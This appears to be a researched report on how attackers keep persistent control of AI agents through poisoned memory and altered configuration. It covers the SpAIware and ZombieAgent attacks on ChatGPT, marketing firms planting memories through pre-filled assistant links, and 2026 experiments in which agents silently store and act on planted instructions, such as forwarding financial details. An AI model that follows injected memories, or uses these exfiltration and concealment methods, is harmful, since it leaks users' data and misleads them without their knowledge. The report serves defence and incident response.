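# How attackers keep a foothold in AI agents after the way in has been closed

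## What an AI agent keeps between sessions, and when an incident is over

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person. It reads files and web pages, runs commands, sends messages and calls other services. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code are agents, and so is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. Agents carry information from one session to the next so that they can be useful beyond a single conversation. An attacker who can change that information may no longer need the flaw that let them in. The entry vector is that flaw, or whatever other channel first gave the attacker influence. Persistence is any change that preserves this influence after a restart, a new session or the closing of the entry vector.

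Malware has long persisted on computers by adding itself to the list of programs that run at startup. With AI agents, an attacker can also keep a foothold by leaving a plain English sentence in a notes file, which a virus scanner is unlikely to flag.

### How a session is put together

The model at the centre of an agent retains nothing by itself. It takes in tokens (words and fragments of words), produces a continuation, and is unchanged afterwards. A conversation seems continuous only because the program around the model resends the earlier exchange at every turn. The context window, the most text the model can take in at once, serves as working memory, and each new session begins with a fresh one.

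The program is therefore responsible for everything that lasts between sessions. When a user starts the agent, the program inherits environment variables, which are named settings that can change its behaviour, for instance by fixing the server to which it sends requests. It also reads settings files, which list the available tools and any hooks, commands that the program runs automatically at set events such as the start of a session. The program then assembles the text for the model, beginning with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Instruction files usually come next. These are text files, such as MEMORY.md or SOUL.md, that the agent loads as guidance. Tool descriptions and entries from long-term memory may follow. The user's first message goes in after all of this, when the context can already hold thousands of words that the user did not type and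 does not see.

Long-term memory is the least visible of these layers, since the agent writes much of it unprompted. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four routes into memory. The agent may carry out an explicit request to remember something. It may apply a standing policy in the system prompt, such as an order to save anything relevant, to whatever it reads. It may summarize a long conversation when the context window fills up or the session ends, which is called compaction. And some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which they load and follow when a similar task comes up. Only the first route needs an explicit request to remember. In the other three, the model judges what is worth keeping, and the user may never find out that it kept anything. Compaction also produces derived memory, meaning a summary, embedding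 (a numerical representation used for searching) or copy made from an earlier memory. Derived memory can still carry an attacker's content after someone has deleted the original.

How an agent loads its memory also matters. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw fetches entries only when the agent calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues tried to plant entries in both, then opened a new session and asked a related question. About 67% of attempts got an entry into HERMES's memory, compared with 34% for OpenClaw. Of the entries that got in, 65% influenced HERMES in the later session, compared with 17% for OpenClaw. The end-to-end success rate, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results, was roughly 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same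 model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from the programs around the model. The absolute rates are less informative, since another model might resist far more of these attempts, or fewer.

### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

Attackers commonly get into an agent through indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection in general still ranks first in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list.

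Conventional software can prevent the equivalent problem by sending a database the command and the customer's input through separate channels, so that the database treats the input as a value whatever the customer typed. A language model has no second channel. Dash and colleagues write that it processes all its inputs as one flattened sequence of tokens, with no structural distinction between instructions and data. Developers insert markers to show whether text comes from the operator, the user or a tool, but the markers are tokens as well. The model has only been trained to tend to follow them, and clever or merely unusual text can defeat that training. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, describes a demonstration in which a web page used OpenClaw's own control markers to make the model call a powerful tool without approval.

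A related weakness, noted by Dash and colleagues, is that a model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from once text from several sources sits in one context. If the agent then saves the statement, any clues the context gave about its source may be lost. According to MITRE, OpenClaw stored web scrapes, user commands and the output of third-party add-ons in the same way, with no trust levels and no expiry date. A sentence from a stranger's web page can therefore reappear a week later looking like something the user said.

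Filters stop only some attempts to poison an agent's memory. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection defences against such attempts. The best, a separate language model acting as a guard, caught 68% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of the attacks that carried recognisable signs, such as an explicit order to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. The lower rate is more worrying, and better pattern-matching seems unlikely to fix it. A false statement about company procedure contains no suspicious instruction for a filter to find, so catching it depends on someone knowing that the procedure is false.

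### Where state persists

An agent's persistent state is everything it loads in a session that an earlier session or another program could have written. The table describes common designs, but products differ, so a responder has to check each entry against the agent in question.

| Place | Who can write to it | When the agent loads or uses it | Does a restart clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | The user; the agent itself; in some products, third-party add-ons | At session start, or when the agent searches its memory | No |
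| Instruction files | The user; an agent with file access; other programs under the same account; contributors to a shared code repository | Usually at session start | No |
| System prompt store (a file or database record) | The operator's staff and deployment tools; anyone with write access to the file or database | At the start of a session, or with each request | No |
| Hooks and settings | The user; an agent with file access; software installers; contributors, where settings travel with a repository | Settings when the program starts; hooks at their set event | No |
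| Environment variables | The process that launches the agent; shell start-up files; deployment settings | When the program starts | Only values that exist nowhere but in the running process |
| Scheduled tasks | The user; an agent that can run commands; other programs under the same account | At the set time, often with no session open | Usually not |
| Chat integrations | Whoever configures the connection; every participant, for the content of a shared thread | When the program connects, and as messages arrive | No |
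| Credentials | The user; administrators; login procedures | When the agent calls the service in question | No; a stolen copy works until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Caches | The program, from whatever it has fetched; other jobs, where several share one cache | When the program next needs the cached item | Caches in working memory, yes; caches on disk or on a server, usually not |

Restarting a compromised AI agent does little to remove an attacker's foothold, though it is most people's first response to a misbehaving program. A restart reliably clears the context window, which may have been the only place where the injected text was easy to see, but it leaves nearly everything else unchanged.

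The rows also differ in whether they depend on the model's judgement. The model reads memories, instruction files and system prompts, and may ignore or refuse to follow them. The surrounding program runs a hook's command directly, whatever the model's judgement. An environment variable that redirects traffic also takes effect regardless of that judgement, so training the model to resist manipulation does not protect against either.

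Credentials are a separate concern because an attacker only has to read them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, notes that developers often keep keys and tokens in an agent's configuration files for convenience, and that these can give access to systems well outside the agent. Cleaning the agent's machine does not remove any copies the attacker has stored elsewhere.

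### What the standard catalogues call these attacks

MITRE sorts techniques by the attacker's aim, such as Persistence (AML.TA0006). Most of the table falls under two techniques, whose names and numbers are unchanged in the July 2026 release.

The first is AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), in which the attacker manipulates the text that an agent's model works from. One variant targets memory (AML.T0080.000) and another targets threads (AML.T0080.001). In the thread variant, a malicious message keeps influencing the agent for as long as the thread lasts, which may span several sessions and include several people. A planted memory is an entry in long-term memory whose content an attacker chose, and planting one is called memory implantation. Dash and colleagues cite Johann Rehberger's 2025 work on Google's Gemini as an example.

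The second technique, Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081), covers changes to the system prompt, knowledge sources, tool settings and security controls. MITRE notes that such a change affects every agent that shares the configuration. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, lists environment variables among the configuration files that attackers target. Config overwrite is a convenient name for persistence by changing an agent's system prompt, instruction files, hooks, environment variables or integrations. The npm worms of 2026 persisted this way, leaving altered agent settings in place after developers had removed the infected packages.

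A file like MEMORY.md is arguably both memory and configuration, so it does not fit neatly under one technique. Sources also differ on where the second technique belongs. MITRE's February 2026 study of OpenClaw put it under Defense Evasion, OpenClaw's own threat model files configuration tampering under persistence, and PromptRiskDB lists the technique under both. An analyst who searches only by aim could miss it.

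MITRE rates both techniques "Demonstrated". On the scale in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), that means the technique has been shown to work in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or on a realistic system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The grades summarise the evidence behind a catalogue entry, so attackers may have tried a technique that is rated only "Demonstrated".

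OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, issued a separate list in December 2025, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. Its sixth entry is ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning. The entry's co-lead reads it broadly, although its title sounds narrower than the two ATLAS techniques together. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published in May 2026, he counts hooks and local configuration files, along with memory, as parts of the environment that an agent trusts. That reading suits a responder better than MITRE's division does, because one intrusion can affect memory, hooks and configuration files.

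### Containment, eradication and recovery

In April 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replaced its 2012 guide to incident response with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The new guidance deliberately leaves out detailed technical procedures, on the grounds that they change too often and vary too much for one static document. Its stages still apply reasonably well to agents.

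Containment means preventing the incident from expanding. With an agent, that could involve stopping the program, cutting its chat integrations and suspending its access to other services. Eradication means removing everything the attacker left behind. Nelson and colleagues say it covers both persistence mechanisms and entry points, and their examples are deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing every vulnerability the attacker exploited. Recovery means restoring systems to normal operation from clean backups, rebuilt systems or clean versions of compromised files, and confirming that they work.

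Putting entry points and persistence mechanisms under one heading makes sense for planning, but it also makes it easy to fix one and report both as fixed. In an AI agent, one can easily remain after the other is gone. Suppose that a web page gets an office assistant to record the attacker's bank account in memory as a supplier's. The developer closes the entry vector with a fix that stops pages of that kind from writing to memory. The foothold remains, because the false account number is still in memory and the assistant will keep offering it whenever someone asks for a payment. If a colleague then finds and deletes the entry, along with any summary derived from it, the foothold is gone, but the money that the firm has already sent to the wrong account is still missing. Undoing the effects is a third job, which involves the bank, the supplier and perhaps the police, and part of it may be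 impossible.

Effects and footholds are sometimes hard to tell apart. While the false memory was active, the assistant may have written a file, scheduled a task or passed on a password, any of which could give the attacker a new way to act. A leaked password that still works is a foothold, while anything the attacker read with it is an effect. Responders therefore have to examine what the agent did during the compromise as well as what the attacker did to it.

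At this point, Nelson and colleagues recommend looking for evidence of persistence on other potential targets as well as on the assets known to be affected, because a superficial check may let the incident continue indefinitely without the organisation's knowledge. They also advise checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. This matters particularly for agents, because restoring a backup made after the attacker planted a memory also restores that memory. Recovery needs a known-good copy, meaning a version of the state that responders have established to predate the compromise or to come from a trusted source.

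The guidance says an organisation should declare the end of recovery based on criteria, but leaves the organisation to choose them. For an agent, a reasonable minimum follows from the three jobs. First, the entry vector must be closed. Second, responders must have checked each place in the table against a known-good copy or rebuilt it, and revoked every credential the attacker could have read. Third, someone must have listed what the agent did under the attacker's influence, then reversed each action or accepted it as a loss. A vendor's announcement that it has fixed the flaw meets only the first condition.

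## Planted memories in ChatGPT and other assistants

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed that a web page could plant a memory in a user's ChatGPT account, and that this memory made later chats in the macOS app leak whatever the user typed, even on unrelated subjects. He called the attack SpAIware. OpenAI stopped the leak in September 2024, but web pages could still plant memories. A year later, another researcher used a planted memory to make ChatGPT leak again by a different route.

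### From a document to a memory

According to Al-Sibai's *You Can Insert False Memories Into ChatGPT, Researcher Finds*, OpenAI released ChatGPT's memory feature as a beta in February 2024 and to the wider public that September. The feature is on by default. The model saves an entry by calling a memory tool, and the program copies saved entries into the system prompt of each new chat, much as HERMES does.

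Rehberger wanted to know whether a stranger's text could trigger the tool. *ChatGPT*, which he published on his blog, Embrace The Red, in May 2024, describes three attempts. In one, he had ChatGPT read a shared Google document containing a list of invented facts and a request to remember them, and ChatGPT saved each one as a memory. According to Al-Sibai, ChatGPT's memory then recorded that Rehberger was more than 100 years old and lived in the Matrix. Rehberger also succeeded in planting memories with an uploaded image.

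Planting memories through web pages was harder. ChatGPT read the page but did not call the memory tool, and Rehberger at first suspected a fixed rule, such as one that disables tools once untrusted text has entered a chat. He then found two ways of wording and timing the request that sometimes worked. A fixed rule would have blocked these too, so he concluded that the protection probably depended on a language model's judgement. He guessed that OpenAI used a second model to look for instructions in the text.

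He also planted dozens of false memories at once, and found that an injection could delete all of a user's real ones. The main visible sign was a short notice above ChatGPT's reply that its memory had been updated. The user could click the notice to see the change.

### Why OpenAI called it a safety issue

OpenAI closed Rehberger's May report as a "Model Safety Issue", meaning it did not consider the behaviour a security vulnerability. Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand the reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the report showed a model accepting a false statement and repeating it later, but did not show anyone stealing anything. AI companies usually treat false statements by a model as a training problem.

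Rehberger objected that the attack damaged the integrity of data stored in the user's profile and affected every future conversation. This seems right. Most people would call it a security flaw if a stranger could add entries to someone's address book by sending them a document, and it doesn't seem to matter that a language model writes the entries here. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* added a case that was harder to call a wrong answer, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT refuse to work in every chat until the user found and removed the entry.

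OpenAI opened a second reward programme for researchers on 26 March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers attacks in which a third party's text reliably takes over a user's agent, even if the problem does not qualify as a security vulnerability. OpenAI still has separate programmes for safety and security, a distinction Rehberger disputed, but a researcher with a finding like his now has a better chance of getting it examined.

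### How SpAIware worked and what the fix closed

In June 2024, Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that used a planted memory to steal data. It relied on a method older than the memory feature. ChatGPT could display images from the web, which requires requesting each image from the server that holds it. If an attacker gets the model to put part of the conversation into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the request delivers that text to the attacker.

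Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* traces the history of this flaw, which Rehberger reported in April 2023. That December, OpenAI introduced a check called url_safe, which tells an app whether an address is safe to display. Each app had to apply the check itself, and only the web version did, not the iPhone app. In 2024 OpenAI released its macOS and Android apps with the same gap.

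Until then, this kind of leak had lasted only as long as the chat that contained the injected instructions. With memory, the attack ran as follows:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that an attacker has prepared.
2. Text in the page causes ChatGPT to save a memory, which is a standing order to send the conversation out through image requests.
3. The user later opens a new chat about something else, and the program loads the memory into the system prompt.
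4. ChatGPT includes an image in each reply, the app requests it, and the attacker's server receives what the user typed and what ChatGPT answered.

The image can be invisible, and the user never has to visit the page again. Rehberger added that a planted memory could in principle also make the assistant fetch new instructions from the attacker's server, letting the attacker change its behaviour remotely.

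OpenAI's fix, in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, stopped ChatGPT from sending messages to a third party through image requests. Embrace The Red wrote at the time that a website or untrusted document could still call the memory tool and store whatever its author liked. The fix also had known gaps through which some information could escape.

A user who picked up the planted memory in August and updated the app in September would have stopped leaking data through that app. But the update, as Rehberger describes it, left the memory in place, and it would have kept loading into every new chat. Because the memory belonged to the account, it would presumably have worked again on any other app that still had an open channel. Rehberger therefore advised users to review their stored memories as well as update the app.

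### ZombieAgent: the same foothold with another way out

By 2025, ChatGPT could connect to a user's Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub accounts through a feature called Connectors. OpenAI had also tightened its rules on links so that ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as it had received it, which should have prevented the model from adding private data to the address. In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware describes a way around this rule found by its researcher Zvika Babo.

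Babo's method got data out without breaking the rule against altering links. The attacker supplied a set of complete links in advance, and ChatGPT sent the data by opening particular ones in a particular order. The requests came from OpenAI's own servers, so a company watching its own network would have had little chance of noticing them.

Babo needed a planted memory to make the leak last, but OpenAI had added two restrictions. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after it had used Connectors, and it would not open an attacker's links if they came from memory. However, it could still read its memory first and then use a connector. An uploaded file could also write to memory, as it could in May 2024. Babo's file planted an instruction to look up a particular email from the attacker before answering the user, and to follow the instructions in it. Because the links were in the email, the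 ban on opening links from memory did not apply. The file also planted an instruction to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

This arrangement is hard to investigate because the planted memory contains no suspicious address, and the harmful instructions are in a mailbox that a person checking ChatGPT's memory may not think to search. The attacker could presumably change those instructions by sending another email. Deleting only the first email would leave the memory in place, and it would direct ChatGPT to the attacker's next message.

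Radware showed that an attacker could get ChatGPT to give dangerous health advice by changing the medical history in its memory of a user, an attack that needed no outgoing channel. Radware sells products that defend against such attacks, which gives it a reason to present them vividly, but Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's reward programmes, reproduced the attack within days of Babo's report of 26 September 2025. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

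According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied them. Like the SpAIware fix, this restricts how data can leave ChatGPT.

### The protections that apply now

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the rule about links in more detail. An independent crawler with no access to anyone's conversations records addresses on the public web. ChatGPT may load an address automatically if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise it has to try another site or show the user a warning. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites would be inadequate, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one. The rule should stop both Babo's and Rehberger's methods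 unless the crawler has already recorded the attacker's links.

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) argues for controlling what information an assistant sends out, because successful injections increasingly resemble the tricks that fraudsters play on people. Recognising one is then as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. A firm that lets its support staff issue refunds caps them because it expects some customers to deceive the staff. Similarly, OpenAI checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from the conversation, and if so, either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says most attempts of this kind that it knows of fail earlier, because the model refuses.

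This design is sensible and fits the finding by Dash and colleagues that filters do worst against injections that look like ordinary facts. But it protects against data theft much better than against false information. A planted memory that changes a medical history or recommends a particular supplier doesn't send data anywhere, so a check on outgoing data won't detect it.

Lockdown Mode has the same limit. This optional setting confines browsing to stored copies of pages, turns off agent mode and blocks most other ways for data to leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced it for organisations in February 2026, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, noted its extension to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, states that the setting does not change memory and that an instruction hidden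 in an uploaded file could still cause an incorrect answer. None of these OpenAI documents describes a control that stops untrusted content from writing a memory.

Much of the work of clearing planted memories therefore falls to the user, and it has become harder since 2024. According to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work?*, a saved memory stays until the user deletes it, even if they delete the chat that produced it or turn the feature off. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also drawn on past conversations, using a background process that selects what seems useful, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. If the user turns this second feature off, OpenAI schedules the information it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves remain.

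Reading through the list of memories, as Rehberger advised, may no longer show users everything ChatGPT remembers. In *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one member replying to chiemi_baba interprets the company's FAQ as meaning that the summary shown to users can leave some memories out. If that member is right, a user can't rule out a planted memory by checking the summary.

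Early in 2025, Rehberger planted long-term memories in Google's Gemini. According to OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory*, he did this by overriding defences meant to restrict Gemini's tools while it handled untrusted content. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that researchers have demonstrated such attacks against Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot as well.

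TechRadar was reporting on work by Forcepoint, a security company that proposes checking memories before an assistant trusts them. The assistant would record each memory's source and whether the user had confirmed it, and would hold back any memory that contradicted an existing one. Recording the source seems the most useful part. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* makes clear that Forcepoint itself built and poisoned the travel assistant in its example, so the example is not evidence that anyone outside a laboratory is planting memories.

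### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

The best real-world evidence of planted memories comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to plant favourable memories of themselves in people's AI assistants, a practice it named AI Recommendation Poisoning.

The method relies on links that open a new chat with a prompt already filled in, which most of the major assistants accept. A company puts such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website or sends it by email. When the user clicks, the assistant receives a prompt to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. In the most aggressive examples, the prompt contained whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to store.

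SpAIware and ZombieAgent both depended on the model following instructions in content it was reading. With a pre-filled link, the instructions arrive as the user's own message and look like an ordinary request to remember something. A defence that treats web pages and documents as untrusted may therefore not apply.

Microsoft's researchers found the cases by reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They counted 50 distinct prompts ("over 50" in the report's summary) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. One company was a security vendor, and all were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. The researchers traced the practice to free software and website plugins advertised as a way to get a site into an assistant's memory, which helps explain why so many unrelated firms used nearly the same wording.

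These numbers show that companies are trying to influence assistants' memory. They probably understate how many, because the search could easily have missed buttons that nobody shared by email. Microsoft also reports that every prompt contained an instruction meant to last, such as "remember" or "in future conversations", but this is largely to be expected, since the researchers were counting attempts to influence memory.

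The count does not measure how often the attempts succeeded, or how many people they reached, since a single prompt may have reached ten people or a hundred thousand. Microsoft does not report how many recipients clicked, how many assistants then saved the entry, or whether any of them later gave a different recommendation because of it. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical, and it demonstrated the stored memory with a fictional website. It also acknowledges that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot. Security teams can follow its advice and search their messages for such links, but a match shows only that someone received or clicked one. They must check the assistant's memory to learn whether the attempt worked.

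Microsoft concluded that the technique was probably already widespread. Its evidence supports that conclusion for marketing but not for theft, because all 31 companies were trying to attract customers.

The difference in motive may not matter much to a person whose assistant now favours one lender or clinic, because someone else has chosen what the assistant remembers. On the evidence so far, businesses routinely try to plant such memories, while SpAIware and ZombieAgent, which steal data, were demonstrations by researchers. It is not known how well the businesses' attempts work.

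Planted memories are also easy to miss. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT services company Conscia, as saying that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. Microsoft could find its cases because the instructions were in links sent by email. The same search would have missed a memory planted through a shared document or a web page, the routes that Rehberger and Babo used.

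## Experiments on delayed memory attacks

Outsiders can rarely see what happens to a planted memory in a real user's account, which is why Microsoft could count attempts but not successes. In an experiment, researchers control the attacker's text, the memory and the later sessions, so they can follow a false entry from start to finish. Several groups did this in 2026 and reported success rates from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as success.

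### Writing, retrieving and acting

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for comparing agents' memory systems, describe the process in a convenient notation. Let τ_t be the record of session t, which includes the user's request, the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and its final answer. Once the session has ended, the memory is

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

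where M_{t−1} is the memory as the previous session left it, and U stands for whatever the memory system does with the new record. Some systems store the record nearly whole, while others extract facts, merge entries or write a summary. When the user makes the next request, x_{t+1}, the program retrieves

c_{t+1} = ρ(M_t, x_{t+1})

and places it before the request. Here ρ is the retrieval method, often a search for the entries most similar to what the user has just asked.

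The attacker enters this process only once, when an indirect prompt injection puts their text into τ_t. After that, the text can influence the agent only through M. For the attack to work, the system must write the attacker's content into memory, a later session must retrieve it, and the model must act on it in that session.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the write succeeds with probability 0.9, a later session retrieves the entry with probability 0.3, and the model acts on a retrieved entry with probability 0.5. The attack then affects any one later session with probability

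0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135.

That may sound tolerable, but someone who uses an assistant every day will soon have had twenty more sessions. The write happens only once, so it enters the calculation once. Given a successful write, each session goes wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the sessions are independent, all twenty go right with probability 0.85^20, or about 0.04. The probability that at least one goes wrong is therefore

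0.9 × (1 − 0.85^20) ≈ 0.87.

Real sessions are unlikely to be independent, and dependence can change this figure a great deal. Suppose the program has a 0.3 chance of loading the entry in every session, and otherwise never loads it. The probability of at least one bad session drops to 0.9 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^20), or about 0.27. If the model also either always acts on the entry or never does, the probability drops to 0.135, the same as for a single session. In all of these cases, an average of 2.7 sessions out of twenty go wrong. Dependence of this kind concentrates the harm on fewer users, who suffer it repeatedly.

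One session can also affect later ones during an attack. An agent that acts on a planted memory may record what it did, which gives later sessions another entry to retrieve. But a user who notices something odd may delete the planted memory and end the attack early.

### Getting the memory written

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a planted memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. They assembled 700 pairs, each with a false memory and a realistic document such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences or how the assistant should behave in conversation. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as how to handle files or which tools to use.

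To write the attack text, the researchers had one language model propose wordings and another criticise the ones that failed. This produced a template that works with many documents and many false memories, so an attacker would not need to write new text for each victim.

The experiments covered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the model managed its own memory through a tool, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the conversational memories and 91.5% of those about actions, while Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. Every model stored a smaller share when a separate program decided what to save, though GPT-5.5's rates were still 75.0% and 46.5%. An older attack that hid the false memory in a fake user review succeeded less than 5% of the time against both GPT models, so a model's resistance to crude attacks is a poor predictor of its resistance to better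 ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. These results confirm that the method works on real products, but they can't be used to estimate its success rate because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

In these tests, the assistant was free to mention that it had saved something. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set the attacker a harder task in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. The attacker can send only one email and gets no feedback. The attack fails if the agent's reply reveals the new memory, because the user could then delete it.

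The researchers trained a language model, MemGhost, to write such emails. During training, they ran its emails through a local stand-in for a typical agent and rewarded MemGhost when the false memory got into the agent's persistent state and the agent's reply did not reveal it. Once trained, MemGhost writes a single email for any given false memory.

The researchers used a real mail server and put each malicious email in an inbox with ordinary ones. After the agent had processed the inbox, they asked it a question in a new session to which the false memory was relevant. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the memory, said nothing about it and later let it affect what it did. MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Sonnet 4.6. With so few cases, each rate is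 uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

Both rates are based on the assumptions that the user will ask the relevant question and will see the agent's replies but not its tool calls or memory files. The second assumption seems fair for most people. It may even overstate what they see, since OpenClaw can check an inbox on a schedule while the user is away, and the user may then get no reply to read.

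Sonnet 4.6 looks much safer in Pulipaka and colleagues' study than in the MemGhost study, partly because the results cover different kinds of memory. Its 6.5% figure in the first study was for memories about actions, whereas MemGhost planted facts and preferences, which Sonnet also stored fairly readily in the first study. The programs surrounding the model differed too. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when they ran it in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. One test is therefore not enough to call any model resistant.

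The best-known earlier result comes from MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025. Its success rate was over 95% for planting a memory and over 70% for the attack as a whole. In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues, who studied agents that work with health records, called the conditions behind those rates idealised. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) object in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that MINJA's attacker has to be one of the agent's users, because the attack plants memories by sending the agent queries. Emailing a stranger is much easier than getting access to their assistant, so the attacks by email are a more realistic guide to the risk for personal assistants.

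### Whether a later session retrieves it

A planted memory has no effect in sessions that do not load it. To test how often false memories would be loaded, Pulipaka and colleagues placed them directly in the store with harmless ones and had a separate model select what was relevant to each new conversation. The selection included the false memory at least 90% of the time when the user's request was on a related topic. For requests on unrelated topics, the rate was between 3% and 18%, depending on the model and the kind of memory.

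An average retrieval rate, such as the 0.3 in the example, can therefore overstate the risk to a user who never raises the topic, who is fairly safe, and understate it for one who raises it every week. Attackers can also make retrieval more likely by wording a memory to resemble the questions they expect users to ask, and Pulipaka and colleagues automated this as well.

An attacker may prefer a memory that stays dormant most of the time. Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant and planted an instruction in its memory by sending it one email. The instruction was to wait until the user discussed their finances, health, taxes, legal affairs or identity documents, and then to email the user's message to the attacker. They counted an attack as successful only if all the personal details in that message reached the attacker.

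In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), the attack still worked after 100 harmless sessions. The highest success rates across four memory designs were 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% on GPT-5-mini. The attacker had considerable help, knowing the assistant's system prompt, tools and memory design and using an automated search to refine each email for up to 40 rounds against a training version of the assistant. Without fresh tuning, the attack succeeded on GPT-5 70% of the time with one memory design and 35% with another.

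Yang and colleagues offer the most detailed comparison of memory designs. They tested five open-source memory systems by linking office tasks into runs of up to 60 sessions. In each run, they added the attacker's text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent continue working. The table gives their results for GPT-5.6 Luna on runs that stay within one area, such as banking or travel. They tuned the attack text to each memory system only for the results in the final column.

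| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once | Later tasks affected, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.0% |
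| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 29.8% |

The retrieval rates already account for runs in which the write failed, so multiplying them by the action rates gives the share of later tasks affected.

Four of the five systems stored the attacker's text almost every time, and they differ mainly in what they retrieve. Graphiti keeps a full account of each session but answers searches with short facts about how things are related, which often leave out the attacker's instruction. Mem0, the fifth system, stored the attacker's text less often. It uses a language model to extract facts from each session, which Yang and colleagues think may discard some of the text.

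The table also shows that affected tasks can cluster heavily within runs. With Letta, the attack affected 15.3% of later tasks but only 16.7% of runs. If each task had independently had a 15.3% chance of going wrong, roughly 65% of runs would have contained at least one bad task, given how long the runs were. Letta supplies its core memory in every session, which is close to the all-or-nothing case in the example. Most runs had no bad tasks, and in the rest the agent must have misbehaved in nearly every task. A-MEM's results cluster too, though less strongly. Some of the clustering may reflect differences between runs, such as the attacker's aim, which varied with the area of work.

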